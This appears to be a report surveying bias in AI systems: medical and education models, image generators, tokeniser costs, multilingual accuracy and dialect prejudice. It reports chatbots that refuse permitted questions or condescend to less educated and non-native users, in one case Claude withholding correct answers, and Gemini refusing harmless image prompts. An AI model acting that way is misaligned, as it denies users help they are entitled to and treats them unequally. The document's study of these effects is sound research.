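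The profile also helped predict whether a remedy would work. It showed strong proxies for marital status in the Adult data, and deleting the strongest one greatly reduced the gap. The same remedy made almost no difference in Folktables, where the profile showed weak proxies. But there is no agreed value at which any of the three numbers is worrying, and the profile cannot distinguish wrong labels from accurate labels that record a real difference between groups.

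### Balanced data can leave a gap

Coverage matters more in medical imaging, at least for some groups. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained neural networks to tell cancerous from harmless marks on the skin. They used a public archive to build seven training sets that ranged from all men to all women, each with equal numbers of cancerous and harmless marks. They tested every model on equal numbers of men and women and repeated the procedure with five random splits of the data.

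The standard model diagnosed men more accurately when they made up 75% or more of the training set. It was about equally accurate for both sexes when women made up 50%, 75% or even 95%, and more accurate for women only when the training set contained no men. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the models rely too heavily on visual cues specific to men.

The results for age were different. The team trained some models mostly on younger patients, others mostly on older patients, and others on equal numbers from five age brackets. All the models did best on patients aged 50 or under, and accuracy generally declined with age. Wrinkles and changes in pigment may hide the signs of cancer in older skin, and adding more pictures would not change that.

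These results are tentative. The team ran no significance tests because they had so few runs to compare. The models also did worse on pictures from Brazil and Italy, where the gaps between the sexes changed. The sex gap may be due to small datasets, since the training sets for that comparison held only about 3,500 images. Raumanns and colleagues point to a commercial skin-cancer program, developed with more than 150,000 images, also mostly of men, that showed no significant difference between the sexes. If dataset size explains why the results differ, the number of images of women matters more than their proportion.

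Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) separated the effects of coverage and labels more directly in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*. Their models outlined tumours on MRI scans of women with breast cancer. Each scan came with one outline from expert radiologists and another from an existing program that was less accurate for younger women. The team could therefore study a real system's label errors instead of inventing them.

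Each model's score measured how far its outline overlapped with the experts', from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). When models were trained on expert outlines for 349 patients from each age group, the average score was 0.730 for women aged 40 or under and 0.770 for women aged 55 or over, a gap of 0.040. The gap was still 0.036 when each age group had the same number of hard cases. Tumours in the younger women were on average 66% larger and varied more in size, so the hard cases in the two groups may have been hard in different ways.

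Training on the program's outlines widened the gap by 66%, to 0.066. The score fell for both groups, but by about twice as much for the younger women. The bad outlines also distorted measurement. When the team judged the original model against them instead of the experts' outlines, its gap appeared to be 0.056, which is 40% too large.

Some of the 0.026 increase in the gap from training on machine outlines could be due to chance, so the percentage may overstate the widening. In another run, Parikh and colleagues used machine outlines for older patients only in cases where the program and the experts already agreed closely. This changed the training data only slightly, yet the gap rose by 0.017, from 0.040 to 0.057, which they treat as no meaningful change.

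### Why average error favours the larger group

Most training programs adjust a model to make its average error over all the training records as small as possible. With two groups, the average error is

(share of group A × error in A) + (share of group B × error in B).

When a model is trained to reduce its average error, errors on a small group count for little. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied models that score pupils' written science answers, about 14% of which came from pupils still learning English. If a change to such a model corrected 1 more answer in every 100 from the other pupils but misjudged 5 more in every 100 from English learners, the average error would fall by 0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 5 = 0.16 percentage points. Training would therefore favor the change, although it would raise the error rate for English learners by five times as much as it lowered the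 rate for the other pupils.

This happens only when the model cannot fit both groups at once. Wang and colleagues think scoring models treat the phrasing typical of fluent pupils as a sign of scientific knowledge. Less than 1% of the answers came from English learners who earned the top score, so a model had few examples that could correct this error.

### How to calculate bias amplification

A model that marks down good answers from English learners can amplify bias. Bias amplification is the gap in the model's output minus the gap in the data. For a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an answer deserves the top score, it can be calculated by counting the model's mistakes.

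Take a group of N pupils, P of whom received the top score from human raters. The model misses some of them, the false negatives (FN), and gives the top score to some others, the false positives (FP). The number of top scores from the model is therefore P − FN + FP. The group's rate was P/N in the data and is (P − FN + FP)/N in the output, so it has changed by

(FP − FN)/N.

The amplification is this change for the higher-rate group minus the change for the lower-rate group. The counts below are invented, but they give an effect about as large as the one Wang and colleagues measured.

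| | Other pupils | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (N) | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Top scores from human raters (P) | 1,500 (25%) | 60 (6%) |
| False positives (FP) | 162 | 10 |
| False negatives (FN) | 150 | 20 |
| Top scores from the model | 1,512 (25.2%) | 50 (5%) |
| Change, (FP − FN)/N | +0.2 points | −1.0 points |

The gap is 19 points in the human scores and 20.2 points in the model's, so the model amplifies the gap by 1.2 points.

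In this example, the model misses a third of the English learners who earned the top score but only a tenth of the other pupils who did, a gap that the measure understates. The measure can also hide mistakes that cancel out. If there were 20 false positives among the English learners instead of 10, their rate would not change, yet the model would still have missed the same 20 pupils. An auditor should therefore report each group's false negative rate as well.

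Wang and colleagues found amplification on all five questions they took from California's state science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human scores. They kept the training sets small, at about 1,400 answers per question, because many real test questions have few answers from English learners. By their figures, each set would have held about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers from that group.

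They then added 20 more real answers of this rare kind. The amplification fell on three questions, in one case from 1.0 to 0.3 points, but hardly changed on the other two. Copying the rare answers already in the set reduced it less on most questions. The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite top answers from other pupils in the phrasing of English learners, keeping the scientific content. Adding 20 of these artificial answers reduced the amplification on four of the five questions, which supports the idea that the models had lacked examples of good science in that phrasing. But the variation between runs was often as large as the improvement, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

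### When more data helps

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a rule that would predict when a group's share of the data matters. They trained pretrained models further on datasets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They used datasets of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, and divided each into groups in several ways.

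The effect of a group's share of the further training data varied widely. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. A skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training left that source out. Three common explanations did not reliably predict which groups gained from a larger share: rarity in the original training data, poor initial performance by the model on that group, and a lopsided mix of labels.

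The way the model represented the groups internally did predict this sensitivity. Like the face-search software, these models turn each input into a list of numbers before making a prediction. If two groups with the same label produce similar numbers, examples from one can stand in for examples from the other, but if the numbers are far apart, the model needs examples from both. Alloula and colleagues proved a version of the claim about similar numbers for models in which only the last step changes during further training. Their evidence that distance between the groups' numbers causes the sensitivity is still preliminary. The breast-scan study fits this account, since its model's internal numbers hardly separated patients by age, and a balanced training set had not removed the age gap.

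*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) used hospital records to test ways of choosing extra data for intensive care models. Two of the usual remedies did not reliably improve results for the group they were meant to help: balancing the groups and drawing on the source with the most patients from that group.

Collecting more records from a group is most likely to help when its cases are rare in the data and different in a way that matters, as the top-scoring answers from English learners seem to be. It will not correct faulty labels, and it may do little if the group's cases are harder to judge from the information available. Before paying for new data, an organisation can train its model on a quarter, a half and all of the group's existing records. If the group's results are no better with all the records than with half, more records of the same kind are unlikely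 to help. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records to test a model rather than train it, because without them nobody can measure the gap between groups properly.

### From small models to large ones

The planted errors are simpler than real ones. Ceccon and colleagues flipped a fixed share of a group's labels in one direction, whereas real errors follow patterns, as when a hospital uses the cost of care as a measure of illness. Their test data had no planted errors but kept any mistakes in the original records. Some of the datasets are also too small to give firm answers. In the German credit data, the original gap of 7 points had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs.

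Researchers don't yet know whether these results hold for large language models and image generators. Retraining such a model for each level of damage to the data would cost far more than most researchers can afford. These models also go through several stages of training, each of which could increase or reduce a bias in the original data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argued in *Position* (2026) that no study has yet measured how an imbalance in the data passes through all these stages. They give the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in a profession as often as women work in it. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to that figure is not enough, and no known training method reliably produces the intended result.

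## Image generators and the people they depict

An image generator makes a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour, so the generator fills these in. Researchers can measure bias by repeating the request many times and counting the results, since one picture of a male doctor is no evidence of bias. If a thousand requests produce 950 men, the generator leans heavily towards men. Where developers used public collections of pictures for training, researchers can also compare the count with the training data.

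### From captions to faces

Image generators learn from captioned pictures on the web. One public collection, LAION-400M, holds about 400 million pairs of pictures and captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the 200 million people who appear large enough in the pictures to classify. About 42% looked male and 35% female, and the rest were unclear or mixed. The software could assign a race or ethnicity to fewer than half. White people made up about 28% of the total, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group.

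Many image generators, including the widely used Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each of many steps, using the prompt in place of a caption. Every picture starts from different noise, so the same prompt can produce a man one time and a woman the next. If most of the training pictures captioned "engineer" show men, most of the engineers in the generated pictures will be men too.

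Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely the output follows the data. For many jobs and social roles, they compared women's share of the captioned pictures with their share of the pictures made by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. The shares in the data accounted for about 64% of the variation in the output. The data is therefore a good predictor, but the generators could still be amplifying its imbalances, since exaggerating them all in the same way would leave the output just as predictable. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the captioned pictures showed people who were not white.

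### What audits have found

In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues examined how Stable Diffusion and other generators depicted 150 occupations, and found that men and white people dominated the pictures, as Gupta and Brown (2026) recount in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 pictures of each occupation from each version. Men appeared in 76% of the 8,000 pictures. Their share was 77% in the two oldest versions, rose to 81% in the next, and fell to 70% in the newest. Women are 48% of scientists in the United States, but they were between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. One version showed women in only 17% of its pictures of teachers, although women are 74% of US teachers.

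Commercial generators from 2025 follow the stereotypes of each job more closely. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 13 of them the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without mentioning their sex. A third of the jobs were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female, and a third neither. The table shows the percentage of men in the US workforce, in all 965 pictures, and in the pictures from two of the generators.

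| Jobs | US workforce | All 13 generators | Runway's Gen-4 | Amazon's Nova Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81% | 93% | 96% | 64% |
| Neither | 50% | 68% | 40% | 44% |
| Stereotypically female | 17% | 23% | 4% | 38% |

Contreras concludes that the generators exaggerate the imbalances in the workforce. His figures support this for stereotypically male jobs. For stereotypically female jobs, the pictures showed a slightly higher share of men than the workforce has, which goes against the stereotype but could be due to chance.

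Nova Canvas and Gen-4 rank differently depending on whether they are compared with an equal split of men and women or with the actual workforce. Nova Canvas came closest of all 13 generators to an equal split. Compared with the workforce, it showed 17 percentage points too few men in the male jobs and 20 too many in the female ones, while Gen-4 was off by 15 and 13 points. Gen-4 almost never showed men in the female jobs, even though men appeared in 47% of its pictures overall. Each figure for a single generator comes from about 25 pictures, so it could easily be wrong by ten points or more. Contreras's company makes the software that wrote the prompts and judged the pictures, though a human checker agreed with 96% of a sample of its judgements.

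Prompts that mention no job can give lopsided results too. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave each of two commercial generators four prompts, 400 times each: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed women in 94% of its pictures, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men in 71%. Changing the wording could reverse OpenAI's result, from 99% men for "a human being" to 72% women for "someone". Face-classification software labelled about 96% of the faces white for both generators, and none of the 1,600 people in Google's pictures Black or Asian.

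In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a dataset of AI-made pictures, the commercial generator Midjourney also depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), by some of the researchers who labelled LAION-400M, covers everyday activities and objects as well as jobs. In its 2.3 million pictures from five generators, women appeared mostly in scenes of care and men in technical or physical work.

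### How sampling can widen a gap

Workforce figures can't show whether a generator has amplified the imbalance in its data or only copied it. Amplification can happen after training, while the generator is making a picture. One cause is a setting called guidance.

Guidance makes pictures match their prompts more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the generator exaggerates the difference. For the prompt "a doctor", this strengthens the features that distinguish pictures of doctors from pictures in general, such as a white coat. If men are more common among the doctors in the training pictures than among people in general, being male is one of those features, and guidance exaggerates it too.

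Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, give a formula for the mix of pictures that guidance aims at. If sex were the only feature that varied, a group's share of the new pictures would be proportional to

(share of all pictures) × (share of doctor pictures ÷ share of all pictures)^w,

where w is the strength of guidance and w = 1 means none. Suppose men are 70% of the doctors in the data and 50% of the people in all pictures. At w = 2, the value for men is 0.5 × 1.4² = 0.98 and the value for women is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. Men's share of the new doctors is therefore 0.98 ÷ 1.16, or 84%. The gap between the sexes was 40 points in the data and is 69 points in the output, an amplification of 29 points.

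The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for a job that is split evenly between women and men in the data, when women are 60% of the people in pictures generally.

| Guidance (w) | Men among doctors | Men in the evenly split job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 60% |
| 3 | 93% | 69% |

Usual settings are higher still. Stable Diffusion 3 usually uses 7, and FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, uses 4. At these settings, the formula would leave almost no female doctors. Real generators shift less than this, presumably because sex is only one of many features that make someone look like a doctor.

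Kim and colleagues measured the real shift for 25 jobs, with four prompt wordings for each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased men's share in 96% of tests on jobs where most US workers are men, and the average increase in those tests was 18 percentage points. It increased women's share in only 40% of tests on jobs where most US workers are women. The result for the evenly split job in the table suggests why. FLUX.2 seems to lean towards women when the prompt is empty, so stronger guidance increases men's share unless women already make up more than about 63% of the pictures for a job.

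The team's remedy changes the empty prompt to offset this bias. At the guidance setting with the worst imbalance, this cut the more common sex's average share of FLUX.2's pictures from 94% to 86%. Most of the imbalance remained and would have to be corrected in the model itself.

The number of steps a generator takes to make a picture also affects whom it depicts. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" thousands of times, varying the number of steps from 6 to 250 without retraining the model. As the steps increased, men's share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women's share fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality, as scored by a program that predicts people's preferences, soon stopped improving, but men's share kept rising. Roos and colleagues suspect that with few steps, small calculation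 errors push some pictures towards rarer results.

They did not measure how many lawyers in the training data were men, so this result shows that the settings change the bias, but not that they amplify the bias in the data. To test for amplification, the team trained small models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where each digit had its usual colour 90% of the time. A trained model used the usual colour less than 90% of the time when run with few steps and more than 90% of the time with many. A generator's bias therefore depends partly on its settings, and an audit should report them. The change for lawyers was still small compared with the imbalance, which was present at every setting.

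All this evidence comes from models that outsiders can run on their own computers. It may not apply to every commercial system, since companies build some of them differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), for example, describes an image generator built into the general-purpose GPT-4o model.

### Captions mention what is unusual

Some apparent bias amplification comes from comparing the output with the wrong part of the training data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each occupation, they took 500 training pictures whose captions named the job and generated 500 pictures with each of four prompts. On average, women's share was 12.6 percentage points further from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures, which looks like strong amplification.

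But people who write captions tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. Captions gave the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures overall, 40% where the caption mentioned sex, and 10% where it did not. The test prompts never mention sex, so the fair comparison is with pictures whose captions don't mention it either. When asked for an engineer, the model showed women 10% of the time, the same share as in those pictures.

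Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. "President" in a caption may mean the head of a company or a basketball team, while the bare prompt produced heads of state. Leaving out captions that mentioned sex reduced the average amplification from 12.6 to 8.7 points. When Seshadri and colleagues also chose the captions most similar in wording to the prompts, it fell to 4.4 points. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it was only 0.7 points, or 2.1 for the captions that did not mention sex.

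So Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly reproduced its data, and some of the remaining difference may come from guidance. However, the averages exclude jobs where the majority switched from one sex to the other between the data and the output, and these could be among the worst distortions.

The correction also makes no difference to someone who types "an engineer" and gets a man nine times out of ten, but it points to a different remedy. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" may do little for the prompt "an engineer", because the model can learn the two phrases separately. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble the prompts people use. If captions mentioned men's sex as often as women's, women would make up 25% of the engineers whose captions don't mention sex, instead of 10%.

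### Google's correction of February 2024

A company can also try to correct the pictures after training. In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that created pictures of people, using a model called Imagen 2. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, later explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Gemini's users come from all over the world, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

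The tuning also affected prompts about history. Gemini produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and apparently refused to create pictures of white people. The images spread quickly online. Fox Business reported in *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* that Google stopped Gemini from generating people that Thursday and published Raghavan's explanation the next day.

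Raghavan blamed tuning that "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and a model that had become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts. He denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to depict any group.

He did not explain how the tuning worked. One common idea is to add words to the user's prompt, such as the name of an ethnic group, before the generator receives it. Contreras thinks a similar method may explain Nova Canvas's even results. Adding words this way works for "a doctor" but fails for "a soldier in Nazi Germany", unless another step first checks whether the prompt already implies who the people were.

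Two years later, Balestrio found the opposite fault in a newer Google model. When prompted with "a person", it generated people who were nearly all white, although Raghavan had wanted variety for open prompts like this. However, Balestrio used the developer interface, and the Gemini app may add its own corrections.

### Choosing a target

The training data help find the cause of a bias, but they make a poor target for a generator's output because they reflect what people happened to post and how they captioned it. Workforce statistics suit a picture meant to inform, such as a textbook illustration of who works in hospitals today. Using them requires choosing a country and job category, which a short prompt rarely specifies. In the United States, women are about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, so Gupta and Brown had to use an average for "cleaner". If the prompt only says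 "someone", there is no workforce figure to use. Equal shares are easy to define for two sexes, but for race somebody has to decide which groups to count. Equal shares also give false pictures of the past.

Raghavan's distinction is a sound starting point. Images should be accurate when a prompt specifies a person, place or period, and varied when it doesn't. For open prompts about jobs, a reasonable rule would accept any share between the real workforce's and one half, since people can disagree in good faith about where in that range a generator should fall. Nova Canvas meets this rule in both groups of stereotyped jobs, while Gen-4 fails in both. Every version of Stable Diffusion also fails when the prompt is for a scientist.

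A generator that shows each group in the right proportion may still depict some groups less favourably than others. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators for images of people of named ethnic groups and nationalities, without mentioning looks. They scored the faces with programs trained on human ratings of attractiveness. On both main measures, every generator's white faces scored higher on average than its Black faces. Because the scoring programs may themselves favour white faces, the team also ran them on photographs of real people, where the gap was at most about half as large.

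Alvero and colleagues then asked 570 US adults to rate job candidates. People who had seen candidates with very attractive AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to later candidates shown with photographs of real people, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs did not have this effect.

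## Chatbots and users of other languages and dialects

Chatbots learn mostly from web text, which is very unevenly divided between languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) chose 30 languages for a test using estimates of their shares of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. By these estimates, English makes up about 41% of the archive, and no other language in the test reaches 6%. The shares don't follow the number of speakers. Czech has 10 million speakers and 1.15% of the text, while Arabic has 370 million speakers and 0.65%. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about one millionth of the text.

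As with the pupils' science answers, training favours the languages that supply most of the examples. Some of what a model learns from them carries over to other languages. A model trained on English text about photosynthesis can often answer a question about it in Swahili. But it can't learn Swahili grammar from English text, or facts that people have written down only in Swahili.

### The price of a sentence

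Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, until the list reaches a set size. Common English words end up as one token each, but a word in a language that was rare in the sample may take many tokens because few merges happen in that language.

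This matters because vendors charge programmers by the token. They also use tokens to measure the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once.

In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 pieces of programming help for beginners into five languages and counted the tokens. With the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the Bengali text took on average 1.56 times as many tokens as the English, the Tamil 2.09 times as many, and the text in Yoruba, a West African language, 2.37 times as many. The table applies these ratios to an English sentence of 20 tokens, using GPT-4o's May 2026 price of $2.50 per million input tokens and its context window of 128,000 tokens.

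| Language | Tokens in the sentence | Cost of sending it a million times | Sentences that fit in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | $50 | 6,400 |
| Bengali | 31 | $78 | 4,100 |
| Tamil | 42 | $105 | 3,100 |
| Yoruba | 47 | $119 | 2,700 |

A tutoring service in Yoruba would pay more than twice as much as one in English for the same lesson, and its model could take in less than half as much material before the start of the lesson dropped out of its context. Yoruba probably needs more tokens because its accents and the dots under its letters rarely appear in the text that tokenisers learn from. An unfamiliar script can't be the reason, since Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet. Roy and colleagues translated the Tamil and Yoruba text by machine and checked it only for obvious faults, so those two ratios are less certain than the Bengali one.

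Bengali took about 4.5 times as many tokens as English even with the tokenisers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral 7B, two models that anyone can download for free. A school that runs one of these models on its own computers avoids usage fees, but the model replies more slowly in Bengali than in English and can handle much less text at once.

GPT-4o is an old model, but OpenAI's GPT-5 family uses the same tokeniser, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026). Serval, who has built a competing tokeniser for French, compared seven tokenisers from widely used 2026 models on translated news. French took between 31% and 58% more tokens than English. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, took 2.4 times as many as English with Google's Gemma 3 and 14.3 times as many with Mistral's tokeniser. Chinese took 5% fewer than English with the tokeniser of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The number of extra tokens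 therefore depends heavily on what each vendor chose to put in its vocabulary. Some languages still take many more tokens than English even with improved tokenisers. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) counted tokens in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Amharic took 10.0 times as many as English with OpenAI's 2023 tokeniser and 6.8 times as many with the newer one.

Serval also showed that the mix of languages in a tokeniser's training text causes much of the difference. He trained several small tokenisers on equal amounts of text, varying only the share that was French. With no French at all, French took about 1.8 times as many tokens as English. At 25% French, it took 1.17 times as many. Raising the share from 25% to 75% cut the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. With two languages, a modest share is enough to close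 most of the gap, but a commercial tokeniser has to divide its vocabulary among many more.

On long tasks, the difference in price between languages can be larger than the difference in tokens. Many programs resend the whole conversation at every turn, so the prompt keeps growing. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google charges $2 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated an agent whose conversation grows by 5,000 tokens a turn in English and 7,050 in French. The French prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each French turn costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

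It may be possible to reduce the number of tokens that an already trained model needs for text in some languages. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, added new tokens for characters that a model otherwise receives in several pieces. In 12 languages, a small model often produced nearly the same internal numbers for text encoded with the new tokens as for the same text encoded the original way.

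### Accuracy in other languages

The best models now answer exam questions almost as well in languages with little training data as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives its Claude models' scores as a percentage of their English scores. An earlier Anthropic table gives scores on a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects, professionally translated into 14 languages. The ranges below run from the weakest model in each table to the strongest.

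| Language | Earlier table | Current table |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 92.4–96.8% | 96.6–99.4% |
| Bengali | 90.4–95.7% | 95.4–99.2% |
| Swahili | 78.3–91.1% | 94.0–99.2% |
| Yoruba | 52.7–80.3% | 87.0–98.5% |

The two tables may not use the same settings, so part of the improvement could come from letting the newer models reason for longer. The choice of model matters more in Yoruba than in Hindi. The strongest current model scores 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, while the weakest scores 13% lower, so it matters which Yoruba speakers can get the better tools (a later section covers who pays for them).

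Answering multiple-choice questions takes less command of a language than writing in it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back again, and three other models judged how much of the meaning was preserved. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of web text, which therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation. The disadvantage for languages with little web text has shrunk with successive model releases. The correlation can't show that web text is the only cause, because the major laboratories also do extra training and testing in the languages with the most web text.

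The same models did badly at spotting grammatical errors. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36. Linguists had kept the sentences that models found hardest, so this score understates how well the models do with ordinary text. The models more often accepted faulty sentences than rejected correct ones, so someone who asks a chatbot to check a letter in Finnish may get it back with errors uncorrected.

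When a language is well represented in training data, a chatbot can even perform better in it than in English. On the commonsense puzzles of *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 8.3 points lower when it reasoned before answering.

### Identical questions from different users

People who write to a chatbot in English may still get different answers depending on who they seem to be. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short biography of the user before each question and changing only the biography. The test put 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice, to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

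All three answered fewer of the misconception questions correctly when a biography described the user as having little education or as not being a native English speaker than when there was no biography. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where Claude clearly did worse for less educated users but GPT-4's small declines could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who both had little education and were not native speakers.

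Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Combined with the 11% refusal rate, this implies that roughly one in twenty of all Claude's replies to less educated foreign users was condescending. Claude also withheld answers from some of these users that it gave correctly to others. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided subjects including nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks.

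The biographies were partly caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. The experiment is more relevant to chatbots that store details about users from earlier conversations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern from prejudice in their training text, or from human raters who rewarded answers that matched their own mistaken beliefs, but the study did not test either explanation.

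It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 would repeat these results. The closest newer test, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), used two fairly small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B. The models were asked to complete Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects such as religion and politics. They refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the user instead made the request in African American English or in Singlish, the English of Singapore, they almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to Wikipedia's text but more negative in tone. A stated identity can therefore still change how a newer model responds, though this test covered race and nationality, not schooling. Only one instruction was in dialect, and the African American English version began with "Yo", so the models may have been reacting to informality as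 much as to dialect.

### How well the request is written

Most users reveal more about themselves through how they write than through the facts they state. In *Lost in Translation* (September 2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens tested which features of non-native English affect a chatbot's answer. They started with real requests for writing help that people had typed to chatbots in Chinese. A language model then translated each request into English several times, at skill levels from 1 to 4 for each of five qualities that language teachers grade: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). One low-level version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

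The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 prompts. The team gave the same 5,000 prompts to each of 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5.

Spelling mistakes in the prompts did not lead to spelling mistakes in the answers. But in a separate test of three models, prompts with thin content, loose organisation or a narrow vocabulary received answers with lower grades for writing. People who use a chatbot to make up for weak English therefore avoid the errors a spellchecker would have caught, but some of the other weaknesses in their writing carry over into the answers.

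Better prompts also led to more useful answers. Each one-level improvement in one quality of a prompt raised the answer's grade by between 0.04 and 0.14 points. Organisation was left out of the calculation because it overlapped too much with the other qualities. If the effects of the remaining four qualities add up, a prompt that is one level lower in all four gets an answer graded about 0.3 to 0.5 points lower. By comparison, making a model ten times larger raised the grade by only about 0.21 points.

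Some of this gap has little to do with being a non-native speaker. Requests rated low for content were vague and short on detail, and people would answer them less well too. Human checkers gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some prompts had lost information. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but better grammar went with slightly worse ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for a penalty on unclear requests than for one on foreign-sounding grammar. The grading model's scores correlated only moderately with those of human graders (0.55), and the study did not test whether users would have gotten better answers by asking in Chinese. Skill in writing prompts also matters in bargaining, as a later section describes.

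### Prejudice against a dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammatical rules. For example, the "be" in "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" marks something that happens regularly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) used sentences like this to look for prejudice that a model might not show when asked directly about race.

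The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English, along with thousands of unpaired tweets in both dialects. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to words like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. Because the prompts never mentioned race, comparing the tweets with their translations tested the effect of dialect alone. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

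The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty". When asked to match writers to occupations, they gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs. They linked it most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages measure how strongly the models associate the dialect with crime but are little help in estimating how often a real system would harm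 someone.

Developers had already tried to remove racism from these models through human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the adjectives each model chose on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

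| What the model responded to | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
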